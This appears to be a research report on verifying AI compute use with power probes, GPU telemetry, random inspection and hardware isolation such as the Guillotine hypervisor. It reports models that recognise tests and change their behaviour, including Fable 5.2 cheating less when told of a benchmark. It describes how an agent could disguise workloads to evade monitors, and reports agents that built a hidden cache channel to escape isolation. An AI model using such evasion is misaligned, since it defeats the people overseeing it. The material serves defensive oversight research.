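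In one test, the model learned that a high score would prevent its release, and it reasoned about tests more as training progressed. This reasoning did not increase in a variant where a low score would prevent release. Models may therefore think about oversight mainly when it affects what they should do.

In ordinary use, OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in only about 1 in 10,000 recent internal coding conversations and 3 in 10,000 ChatGPT replies. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the setting in which the model was actually running. These figures count only written reasoning, and its wording can make it hard to recognise. During training, o3 increasingly used terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to a supposed checker of its work.

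The newest models appear to act more often on the thought that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the report gives little information about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

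### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. The largest effect comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which peralice calls very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it.

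*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that a different kind of warning had almost no effect. The study gave models hints along with questions and counted how often their reasoning mentioned the hints. The models mentioned them in 20.7% of ordinary trials and in 21.8% of trials where they were told that someone was monitoring their reasoning, a difference small enough to be chance.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) collects other conflicting results. In one study, changing models' internal awareness of tests changed their safety-related behaviour, but in different directions for different models. In another, adding or removing written remarks about being tested changed open models' answers little or not at all. One explanation is that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently, a finding by Nayan and colleagues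 cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A model can therefore recognise a test without being able to do the other two.

Most of the weak effects were found in older or open models, so they offer little reassurance about Fable 5.2 and its successors. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

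### How far this applies to hardware

A test scenario contains clues in its text, such as an implausible company or a conveniently placed temptation, whereas a current probe adds nothing to the prompt. The recognition rates above therefore do not indicate how often a model would detect a probe.

The clues in a test also tell a model *when* to behave. Suppose that 1% of conversations are tests, and that a model recognises 80% of them but also mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. This is roughly what an AUROC of 0.88 allows. If the model misbehaves only when a conversation looks real, the chance that it is in a test is

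0.01 × 0.2 / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.8) ≈ 0.25%.

The model's ability to recognise tests has reduced its chance of misbehaving during one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 400. That ability doesn't help it avoid being measured by a power meter that runs all the time, during both tests and real work, even if the model knows about the meter.

General suspicion probably does carry over. A model trained on the published papers could conclude that a careful company measures power, just as o3 concluded that someone could see the code it ran. It would be unwise to base a safety argument on the assumption that a capable model has never considered that its power use might be measured.

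### What an agent would have to control

Once an agent suspects it is being metered, its remaining option is to change its workload, because that changes the signal. How much it can change the workload depends on what it controls.

| What the agent controls | What it can change | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own text | The length of its answers and when it calls tools | Other users' requests share the chip, and the model cannot start a training step |
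| The code of its own jobs | The order and size of the operations | Disguises usually cost speed or learning |
| The schedule | When the work runs, and on which chips | The scheduler keeps records |
| Other people's jobs | The ordinary work that surrounds its own | It needs permissions that most agents lack |
| Root access to the host | Power limits, clock speeds and software readings | An outside probe still measures the real current |

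A model that can only produce tokens has very little influence over the monitored signal. If a server handles 256 requests at once, one answer accounts for about 0.4% of them. All 256 answers may come from the same model, so a shared tendency to write long answers would show up in the total. But the copies have no access to one another's conversations or to a common clock, so more precise coordination would be hard.

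Such a model would also gain little from disguising its power use, because it only runs inference and its harmful answers produce power readings similar to those of harmless ones.

An agent that can launch its own jobs can do much the same things as a customer renting chips. It could try the disguises that people have designed, but they would slow its work just as much. In Gargiulo and Kulp's worst case, the run took more than three times as long. A company can choose to accept the delay, but when an agent uses its employer's chips without permission, every extra hour is another chance for someone to notice a missing machine or an unexplained bill.

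The agent would also need to check whether a disguise worked. Rahman and Tajdari's most successful evaders had studied the detector they were trying to evade. An agent with access to NVML readings could use them to test its disguise against its own copy of a published detector. But readings averaged over a second would be a poor guide to what a fast outside probe records, and the agent would not know the verifier's final threshold. Closing the counters to agents therefore hides information and also removes the feedback they would need to improve a disguise.

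An agent could also spoil the reference recording that Kimpson's monitor of declared work uses. The verifier should therefore make that recording before any agent can start jobs on the chip, or while no agent is running.

### Circuits that used unplanned physics

An agent would not need a theory of electronics to find an unexpected physical effect if it could try enough variations and measure the results. Experiments with evolved circuits showed this decades ago.

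In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, set out to evolve a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one. He used a chip whose connections software can rearrange, and limited the circuit to 100 of the chip's cells, with no clock. A program created 50 random arrangements, tested each on the real chip, and combined and altered the best to produce the next 50. After about 5,000 rounds, this produced a working circuit. Several of its cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. They probably affected it through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, influences that ordinary circuit design tries to exclude. The circuit also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

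In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits was a radio receiver that picked up and amplified emissions from nearby computers instead of producing its own signal.

For hardware monitoring, these experiments show that a designer's list of physical channels may be incomplete. But Thompson's program needed to test about 250,000 arrangements and score each one on the chip's physical behaviour. A language model answering users is not scored on power-meter readings, so nothing pushes it towards answers that disturb them.

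Developers could supply that pressure by accident. If they penalised a model during training whenever the power monitor raised an alarm, training would favour any behaviour that avoided alarms, including ways of evading the monitor. Repeatedly discarding versions of the model that set off the alarm would have a similar but weaker effect. OpenAI gives a similar warning about training against a model's written reasoning or against detectors of its internal activity. The safest course is to keep the monitor's readings out of training and to investigate the cause of an alarm instead of training the model until the alarm stops.

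### Keeping the sensors secret

A company could try to hide the monitor from a clever agent. This may work for a while, especially if the equipment is outside the machines and nobody discusses it where agents can read it. But many agents work with internal documents, purchase records and messages. One leaked maintenance note could reveal a sensor, and the company might not find out. Secrecy is even less practical between rival governments, which would insist on inspecting the equipment.

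In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By the same principle, a monitoring scheme should assume that the AI system knows the type of sensor, its position and the detection method. The secret should be something small that the verifier can replace, such as a signing key or the times of the checks.

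A secret detector also gets less outside scrutiny. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector and Rahman and Tajdari's both missed some disguises that had not seemed plausible until somebody tried them. A company that kept its detector entirely private would have to find such gaps on its own.

### Checking at random

Random inspection holds up much better against a system that knows the design. Suppose the verifier examines each five-minute period with probability *q*, and an examination recognises the hidden work with probability *d*. If the work takes *n* periods, the formula used earlier for sampling network hashes gives the chance of catching it at least once as

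*P* = 1 − (1 − *qd*)<sup>n</sup>.

With *q* = 5%, perfect recognition and 100 periods of hidden work (a little over eight hours), *P* is 99.4%. Knowing the formula doesn't help the agent, because it still doesn't know which periods the verifier will examine. But if the whole job takes only one period, *P* is 5%. Random inspection is therefore much better at finding long jobs, such as training, than brief ones.

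The formula also assumes that each examination has an independent chance of success. If *d* is 43%, it gives about an 89% chance of detection over the same eight hours. But a disguise that gets past the detector once may get past it every time. If 43% of disguises always fail and the rest always succeed, a hundred checks catch hardly more than a few do, and random timing doesn't help against the disguises that the detector misses.

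The agent must also be unable to notice the inspection, as it might if a profiler slowed its programs. An outside probe can instead record continuously, and the verifier can choose random periods to inspect *after* the recording is finished, so there is no schedule to leak in advance. At 38,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample, a day's recording takes about 6.6 gigabytes per chip, which a company could store until the verifier has chosen the periods. The random numbers and the recordings would have to be kept on a system that agents cannot access.

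### Deterrence through uncertainty

Even a small chance of detection might discourage a system that weighs consequences. Suppose it expects to gain *G* if hidden work succeeds and to lose *L* if someone catches it. With a probability *p* of being caught, the gamble is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the loss from being caught is 20 times the gain from a violation, a detection probability above about 5% is enough to deter it. MIRI expects a government to make this calculation when it would lose an entire agreement over one violation.

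It is much less clear whether an AI system would make the same calculation. A model that expects its developers to replace it next month may have little to lose. If one of many copies gets caught, the others may continue. A system that cares about a single task may not see being shut down afterwards as much of a penalty. In all these cases *L* is small, so *p* has to be high.

Some evidence suggests that current models are more restrained when they believe they are being tested. In the summary of his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that removing models' awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour (Hobbhahn, 2025). Fable 5.2's drop in cheating from 34% to 7% also suggests this. But both findings concern tests, where a model may be trying to give the answer it thinks the graders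 want. A message about a power meter might not have the same effect, particularly if the model knew that the meter could not detect what it was doing.

Deterrence also creates a problem for evaluation. If a model behaves well because it believes someone is watching, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. OpenAI gives the example of a service with strict limits on keeping customers' data, where a model might conclude that nobody will log its actions. This matters less for a company that only wants to prevent hidden training on its own cluster, provided the meters cover every chip.

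A bluff would fail first if the system knew the whole design. A sign announcing cameras may deter people who can't tell whether the cameras are real, but a system with the full plans could calculate *p* for itself, so deterrence would be only as strong as the actual monitoring. An honest announcement of strong monitoring would keep its full deterrent effect.

### Separate cores for the supervisor

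Another reply is to give the monitor its own hardware, so that the AI system has no physical path to it. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) applies this idea to the computer that runs a model. It proposes a hypervisor to supervise programs that may be actively trying to escape.

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and its guests share processor cores. The cores keep traces of recent work in caches, which are small stores of fast memory, so a guest can sometimes time its own operations to infer what the hypervisor has been doing. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reported in October 2026 that agents had used processor timing to communicate when asked to get around their isolation.

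Guillotine removes most of this sharing by running the model's software and the supervisor on separate cores, called model cores and hypervisor cores. Each group has its own memory and caches, and no wires lead from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. A hypervisor core, however, can pause a model core, read its memory, run it one instruction at a time, clear its caches or cut its power.

The model still needs to use networks, storage and GPUs. To use one, it writes a request into a small area of memory it shares with the hypervisor, then alerts a hypervisor core. The hypervisor examines the request, contacts the device and puts the answer in the shared memory. It can log every request and answer. A limit on the number of alerts prevents the model from overwhelming the hypervisor. The model's program also cannot create new executable code, which is meant to stop it from rewriting itself.

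A control console outside the machine can set six levels of restriction on the model, from normal operation to the physical destruction of the hardware. The console and the hypervisor cores regularly exchange signals to confirm that both are working, and if the signals stop, the system disconnects itself. Tightening the restrictions takes three of seven administrators, but loosening them takes five, in case the model has manipulated some of the administrators.

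Mickens and colleagues want to prevent a model from discovering how its enclosure works, but their paper makes that harder because later models may learn the design from it. Most of the protection would still work. For example, a model that knew the design would still have no wire to the supervisor's memory. It would, however, have a clearer idea of where to look for mistakes. The main target would be the code that reads its requests, which is why Mickens and colleagues want mathematical proof that the hypervisor's software is correct. The time the hypervisor takes to answer might also reveal something about what it is doing.

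Mickens and colleagues present no prototype of Guillotine and no measurements of its speed. Current AI systems do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, and passing every GPU request through a supervisor might slow them considerably. Guillotine also does not specify how to recognise bad behaviour. It gives a detector very good access to the model, including its memory, but the detector could use any of several methods, each with its own errors. A power probe is simpler and collects far less information, but it shares Guillotine's main advantage, which is that the monitored system has no route to the recorder.

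A model that cannot reach the supervisor might still get around both measures by persuading a technician to connect a cable or add a machine. Mickens and colleagues therefore call for regular in-person inspections for damaged seals and unauthorised hardware.

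## What combined readings can establish, and at what cost

A serious monitoring scheme would combine physical inspections, power probes and other kinds of evidence. An inspector can find an unauthorised cable that a power probe would miss, while a probe keeps recording after the inspector leaves. The value of combining them depends on whether the methods fail for different reasons and how often they lead to false accusations against honest operators.

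### Four questions and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the declared work ran as described, whether that work complies with the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether the operator has undeclared chips. They call their six kinds of evidence "layers" because each one, with supporting methods, could be used to answer all four questions.

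| Question | Features built into chips | Separate devices | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the declared work run as described? | Signed records of how a chip produced its results | Rerunning samples of the work; comparing tapped traffic with the declaration | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence |
| Does the work obey the rules? | Signed results of agreed tests | Tests on separate, trusted chips | The same |
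| Did the declared chips do anything else? | Signed records that the operator cannot withhold | Power sensors; network taps | The same |
| Are there undeclared chips? | Chips that refuse to run without approval | Tracking chips from factory to disposal; locked servers | The same |

A power sensor mainly helps with the third question. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier use it for accounting, by looking for declared jobs that took too long, more power use than those jobs needed, and a physical signature that did not match them. They treat the simpler task of classifying work as training or inference as a supplement, because the result is too coarse to settle any of the four questions.

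A well-informed cheat will exploit whichever question the scheme covers least well. Suppose a scheme would catch 99% of false declarations, 95% of forbidden work, 90% of hidden work on declared chips and 30% of undeclared clusters. The cheat would build an undeclared cluster and face a 30% chance of detection. Better probes on the declared chips would not raise that chance. An operator could also commit several small violations that add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the limit for each question at, say, half the overall limit.

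Evidence from people also protects the sensors, because tampering with thousands of devices takes accomplices who might report it. Many people work on a large AI model. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. This protection will weaken as AI systems do more of the work. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training those systems to report violations, though a developer could remove that behaviour.

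### A near-term design

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, combines fewer kinds of evidence and aims for a system that governments could install in weeks or months. The design relies on network taps, hashes and sampled reruns, which take place in an isolated room inside the operator's building. Each side has a computer there that it trusts. The two computers also check the work against the rules, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

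A challenge can go wrong in three ways. If the operator cannot produce data that match the hash, it fails outright. If the rerun gives a different result, the declaration may be false or the equipment faulty, and an investigation follows. If the two computers' outputs differ, nothing leaves the room and the discrepancy needs investigating. Because the hashes remain on file, the verifier can re-examine old samples with better software, so a cheat has to evade future tests as well as current ones.

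The analog sensors in this design detect radio signals and sound that might carry data out of the building, but they do not measure the computation. Cankaya lists resource accounting and optional memory tests as supporting methods for ruling out undeclared work, and power meters could do some of that accounting.

### One alarm in four

Any of these methods will raise false alarms, and when violations are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, of which 100 are secretly training. Rahman and Tajdari's counter-based detector flags 98.9% of training windows and 3.06% of the others. In a single window it would therefore raise

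100 × 0.989 ≈ 99 true alarms and 9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303 false ones.

Only about one alarm in four is correct, compared with 97.4% of alarms in Rahman and Tajdari's data, where training was much more common. Over the 2,880 half-minute windows in a day, the site would produce about 870,000 false alarms.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11% for nine in ten alarms to be correct while the detector still caught the same share of training. Raising the detector's threshold would lower the rate, but the verifier would miss more training.

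### Waiting for more windows

Another remedy is to wait for several suspicious windows, as Kimpson's monitor does with its rule of three in five. If the detector's mistakes were unrelated from one window to the next, an honest chip with a false-positive rate *f* would meet that condition with a probability of about

10*f*³(1 − *f*)² ≈ 0.027%.

The 9,900 honest chips would then produce about three false alarms over five windows. Nearly all the training chips would still trigger an alarm, so about 97% of alarms would be correct.

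In practice, mistakes in different windows are correlated, partly because Rahman and Tajdari's windows overlap. A verifier can fix the overlap by spacing the windows out, but it is harder to deal with the fact that a chip usually runs the same program from one minute to the next. A program that resembles training now will probably still resemble it in five minutes. If 1% of the honest chips, or 99 of them, run such a program, they will keep triggering alarms however long the verifier waits, and only about half of all alarms will be right.

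The false-positive rate can also change from day to day. Kimpson chose his threshold so that 5% of windows in one day's recordings of declared work exceeded it. In recordings from the day before, only 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows exceeded it. That difference meant fewer false alarms, but an equally large increase would produce more alarms than the verifier's staff could handle.

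Kimpson and colleagues handle repeated windows more carefully in their simulated study of a building's power meter. For each five-minute window they calculate *p*, roughly the share of honest windows that look at least as much like training. They then multiply a running score by

*e* = 1/(2√*p*).

A window with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, one with *p* = 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a higher *p* lowers it. The multiplier averages 1 on honest work. The alarm sounds when the score passes 1,000, which takes five windows in a row at *p* = 0.01. If honest windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1% however long the verifier watches. The alarm sounded three times in 2,000 simulated days of honest work.

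Against the most effective disguise, the test caught 44% of training runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The same test would never catch 25 of the 200 runs, because their scores did not grow on average. Each run kept the same rhythm all day, so waiting longer did not expose a rhythm that the meter had missed earlier. A real building might also have legitimate equipment that repeats the same misleading pattern for weeks, which would violate the assumption behind the 0.1% limit.

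A verifier can also combine alarms across chips. If 100 chips work on one job and the errors are random, an honest job will set off about three alarms in a window, while a training job will set off about 99. But an honest job that resembles training could set off all 100 at once.

Somebody then has to decide whether an alarm indicates cheating or a malfunction. Cankaya points out that alarms deter nobody if the operator can always blame a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating. Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly burdensome responses: ask for an explanation, investigate, demand more intrusive checks, pause the cluster, and impose partial penalties. The parties would need to agree on these steps in advance and test the equipment long enough to recognize its ordinary faults.

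### When a second channel helps

A second kind of sensor can remove the persistent mistakes that waiting leaves behind, but only if it does not make the same ones. Let *A* and *B* be alarms from two sensors. After *A* has sounded, *B* changes the odds that a chip is training by the factor

*P*(*B* | training, *A*) / *P*(*B* | honest, *A*).

Both probabilities apply only to chips that have already set off *A*. At the site with 10,000 chips, a chip that sets off one alarm has a 25% chance of being used for training. An alarm from a second detector with the same error rates would raise that to 91% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's. If the second detector made its mistakes on exactly the same chips, the probability would stay at 25%.

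Whether two sensors provide independent checks or redundant ones can depend on the method of evasion. An outside probe exposes forged counter readings. But if the operator reshapes the training so that its real current resembles that of inference, the counter and the probe both accurately measure a disguised workload. Rahman and Tajdari argue that monitoring the chip, the cluster and the building would force an evader to defeat all three at once, with each adding to the burden. Their argument is good for forged readings but weaker for disguised work, because one change to the program may alter the power readings at every level.

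Batteries that smooth a building's power draw hide the training cycle from the building's meter but not from a probe at the chip. Kimpson and colleagues note that a meter on the battery would also reveal the cycle, since the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

Some measurements are of little use without others. For example, rerunning the declared work tightens Kimpson and colleagues' limit on hidden computation only if the verifier also knows the chips' clock speed. They suggest that an antenna beside the rack might measure this, because a circuit radiates at the frequency at which it switches, but they have not tested the idea. A trusted reading of the power the chip uses for things other than arithmetic would also lower their most favourable limit from 5.9% of capacity to 3%.

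Monfared and colleagues' timing tests also complement the counters, because they do not rely on the same firmware.

Sensors can also share a fault that comes from their calibration data. In one of Kimpson's tests, the model of normal work was built from text generation alone, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idle time. The model scored idle time as so unusual that the threshold rose far too high. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work. Running some known training exposed the fault, since the monitor flagged only 0.17% of it. If a power monitor and a traffic monitor were both calibrated while the operator was secretly training, both could treat that training as normal.

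### Where training and inference blur

Detecting training would not be enough to show a violation, because a site might have permission to fine-tune models or run small training jobs. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker would find the cycle of a permitted job as well as a forbidden one. To tell them apart, the verifier would have to estimate each job's size from its energy use, which is unreliable when the operator is trying to mislead.

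Some inference also resembles training, such as large batch jobs or work on servers that only process prompts. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of harmless cycles for each building, as gravitational-wave observatories do for noise from their own instruments. An operator who knew the list could adjust a training run to match an entry on it.

Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference within a single project, because the model's attempts at each task are inference and only the updates that follow are training. Suppose the model generates *k* tokens for each token it trains on, and a training token takes three times as many operations as a generated one. Training steps then account for

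3/(3 + *k*)

of the operations. That is 75% when *k* is 1, but only 23% when *k* is 10. If separate chips generate the attempts, a sensor on those chips will correctly report inference, even though every chip is helping to train the model. Network traffic might give a better clue, because the chips generating the attempts need fresh weights after each round of updates.

Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running more copies, and a training detector would not register either change. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect, and doubts that limits on total training computation, or on the ratio of training to inference, would be enough.

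Many other rules do not depend on the distinction at all:

| Rule | Must the verifier separate training from inference? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| These chips must stay idle | No | Power close to the idle level |
| The chips may do only the declared work | No | Current and traffic that match the declaration |
| Only approved models may run | No | Reruns of sampled traffic |
| Developers must test a model before releasing it | No | Tests on a copy that the developer cannot later swap |
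| Nobody may use a model for certain purposes | No | Review of sampled prompts and answers in the isolated room |
| No training run may exceed a certain size | Yes | Training cycle, gradient traffic and energy |

Power readings are most convincing for the first rule. The server that Latif and colleagues measured drew over four times as much power when training as when idle, a gap too large for ordinary measurement error to explain. The verifier needs evidence about content to check the rules on which models may run and what people may use them for, and power readings can only help show that the records are complete.

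All of these checks are less effective at small scale. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, and they expect small deployments to fall within the sensors' margin of error. Someone running a dangerous model on a few servers could therefore escape detection by the power sensors even if the sensors worked as designed.

### What the verifier might learn by accident

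NVML telemetry contains no weights, training data or text, but people can still infer secrets from it. Chaudhuri and colleagues, for example, identified language models' families from power and temperature readings. More detailed measurements reveal more. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that used physical signals to recover a neural network's layer types, settings and overall architecture.

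Recovering the weights is much harder. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a two-layer image network on a small Nvidia computer, with a probe right next to the exposed chip. They also detected signals a metre away, through glass, from a desktop GPU running a language model, but describe that part of the work as exploratory. They add that a thief may not need every weight if a company has adapted a public model with LoRA, because only the comparatively small set of added numbers is secret.

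Qaiss and colleagues tested how far such attacks could go by giving a simulated attacker noise-free measurements. The attacker needed 5,000 recordings to make a usable copy of a simple eight-layer network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 recordings were not enough. With realistic noise, recovering even the first layer required more than ten million. Large language models are far bigger than any of these networks, so stealing their exact weights through a power probe seems unlikely, although better attacks may appear.

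Exposure of users' text is a more immediate worry. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes classifiers that infer the topic of a conversation from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets, without decrypting them. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) aims to extract both a model's output and its users' prompts from the electromagnetic emissions of small devices. This complicates putting an antenna beside the rack to read the clock speed, because the antenna might also pick up information the operator is entitled to keep secret.

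The simplest safeguard is to measure no more than the check requires. Gargiulo and Kulp found that a much slower recorder works almost as well for ordinary workloads, though nobody has shown that slow recordings are harmless. Keeping raw recordings inside the building and releasing only hashes or verdicts also helps. In Cankaya's design, the operator can recompute these outputs, and the operator's equipment retransmits them on its own schedule so that a malicious device cannot hide messages in the timing.

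Even a verdict can leak a little information. A dishonest computer in the isolated room could give a wrong answer on purpose, and each deliberate fault would pass one bit to the verifier. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate. Inspectors could also leak information, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the host country's representatives accompany them everywhere, as they do in nuclear inspections.

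### Who would install, read and pay

A company that only wants to watch its own agents, or a cloud provider that wants to check its customers, can start with the counters already in its GPUs. The hardware costs nothing extra, and the company reads the results itself. According to Ansari, cloud providers already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and fraud detection. These records are a natural starting point for domestic regulation, but each provider's records cover only its own business, so a customer can split a large job among several providers and none of them will see all of it.

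An agreement between rival governments needs devices that both sides accept. Baker and colleagues would have both sides vet the designs, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. The operator would limit what the devices can transmit, and the verifier would check them for tampering. Precise accounting might require one sensor or tap per chip, or millions of devices worldwide. One power sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less precise. A site with 100,000 chips in racks of 72 would need about 1,400 sensors instead of 100,000.

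Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 a chip, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, 1% is $300 per chip, or $30 million for 100,000 chips. This budget has to cover sensors, taps, guards and the trusted computers that rerun samples. Cankaya's earlier estimates for the parts of all three kinds of network tap total 0.5% to 2% of a data centre's cost. The 1% target is therefore tight even before counting the other expenses, though the 10% limit leaves much more room.

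Nobody has settled who would pay. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes, philanthropists or DARPA could fund the research, and that companies could volunteer for pilot programmes. They deliberately leave open which organisation would run the finished system.

### Workable, premature or open to abuse

Rahman and Tajdari consider telemetry monitoring viable and think the defender has the advantage, especially when training uses several GPUs, provided that hardware protects the readings from forgery. Ansari is more doubtful about treaties, because the mechanisms they need most are the least developed. For example, secure counting of operations on the chip might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari still does not recommend waiting, because a few companies currently make nearly all advanced chips, which makes it practical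 to build monitoring into them, and this concentration may not last.

Cankaya tries to avoid the delay by using existing parts instead of new chips. That seems the better option if governments want something soon, but the proposal is still a draft and does not settle what counts as a serious violation or how to tell cheating from malfunction. A company that monitors its own agents has a much stronger case for starting, because it controls the hardware, can investigate an alarm without a diplomatic incident, and loses little if the first version works poorly.

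Baker and colleagues favour verification but warn that a badly restrained system could expose trade secrets, slow innovation and concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. They would leave small users alone, and are wary of tools that enforce rules as well as check compliance. A chip that stops working without regular approval gives great power to whoever grants the approval, so they would require several parties to agree before anyone could use that power. A passive power sensor carries less risk of abuse because it cannot switch anything off.

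### What the law requires

The main laws and policies that Ansari reviewed in April 2026 rely on companies' own figures. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports on large training runs and clusters, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing. Ansari found that none of the three had an independent technical way to check whether reported figures were accurate, or whether a company had reported all its training runs. American export controls have a similar gap, because they restrict who may buy advanced chips but provide no way to check how buyers use them.

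Voluntary arrangements have gone slightly further. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests using hardware security features. The pilot tested models but did not monitor what else the chips were doing.

The closest thing to a monitoring requirement comes from a manufacturer, Nvidia, which now requires overseas cloud companies to send telemetry. The rule is meant to find smuggled chips, so where the chips are matters more than what they compute. The same telemetry could be used in a training detector like Rahman and Tajdari's, but Nvidia has not announced such a use.
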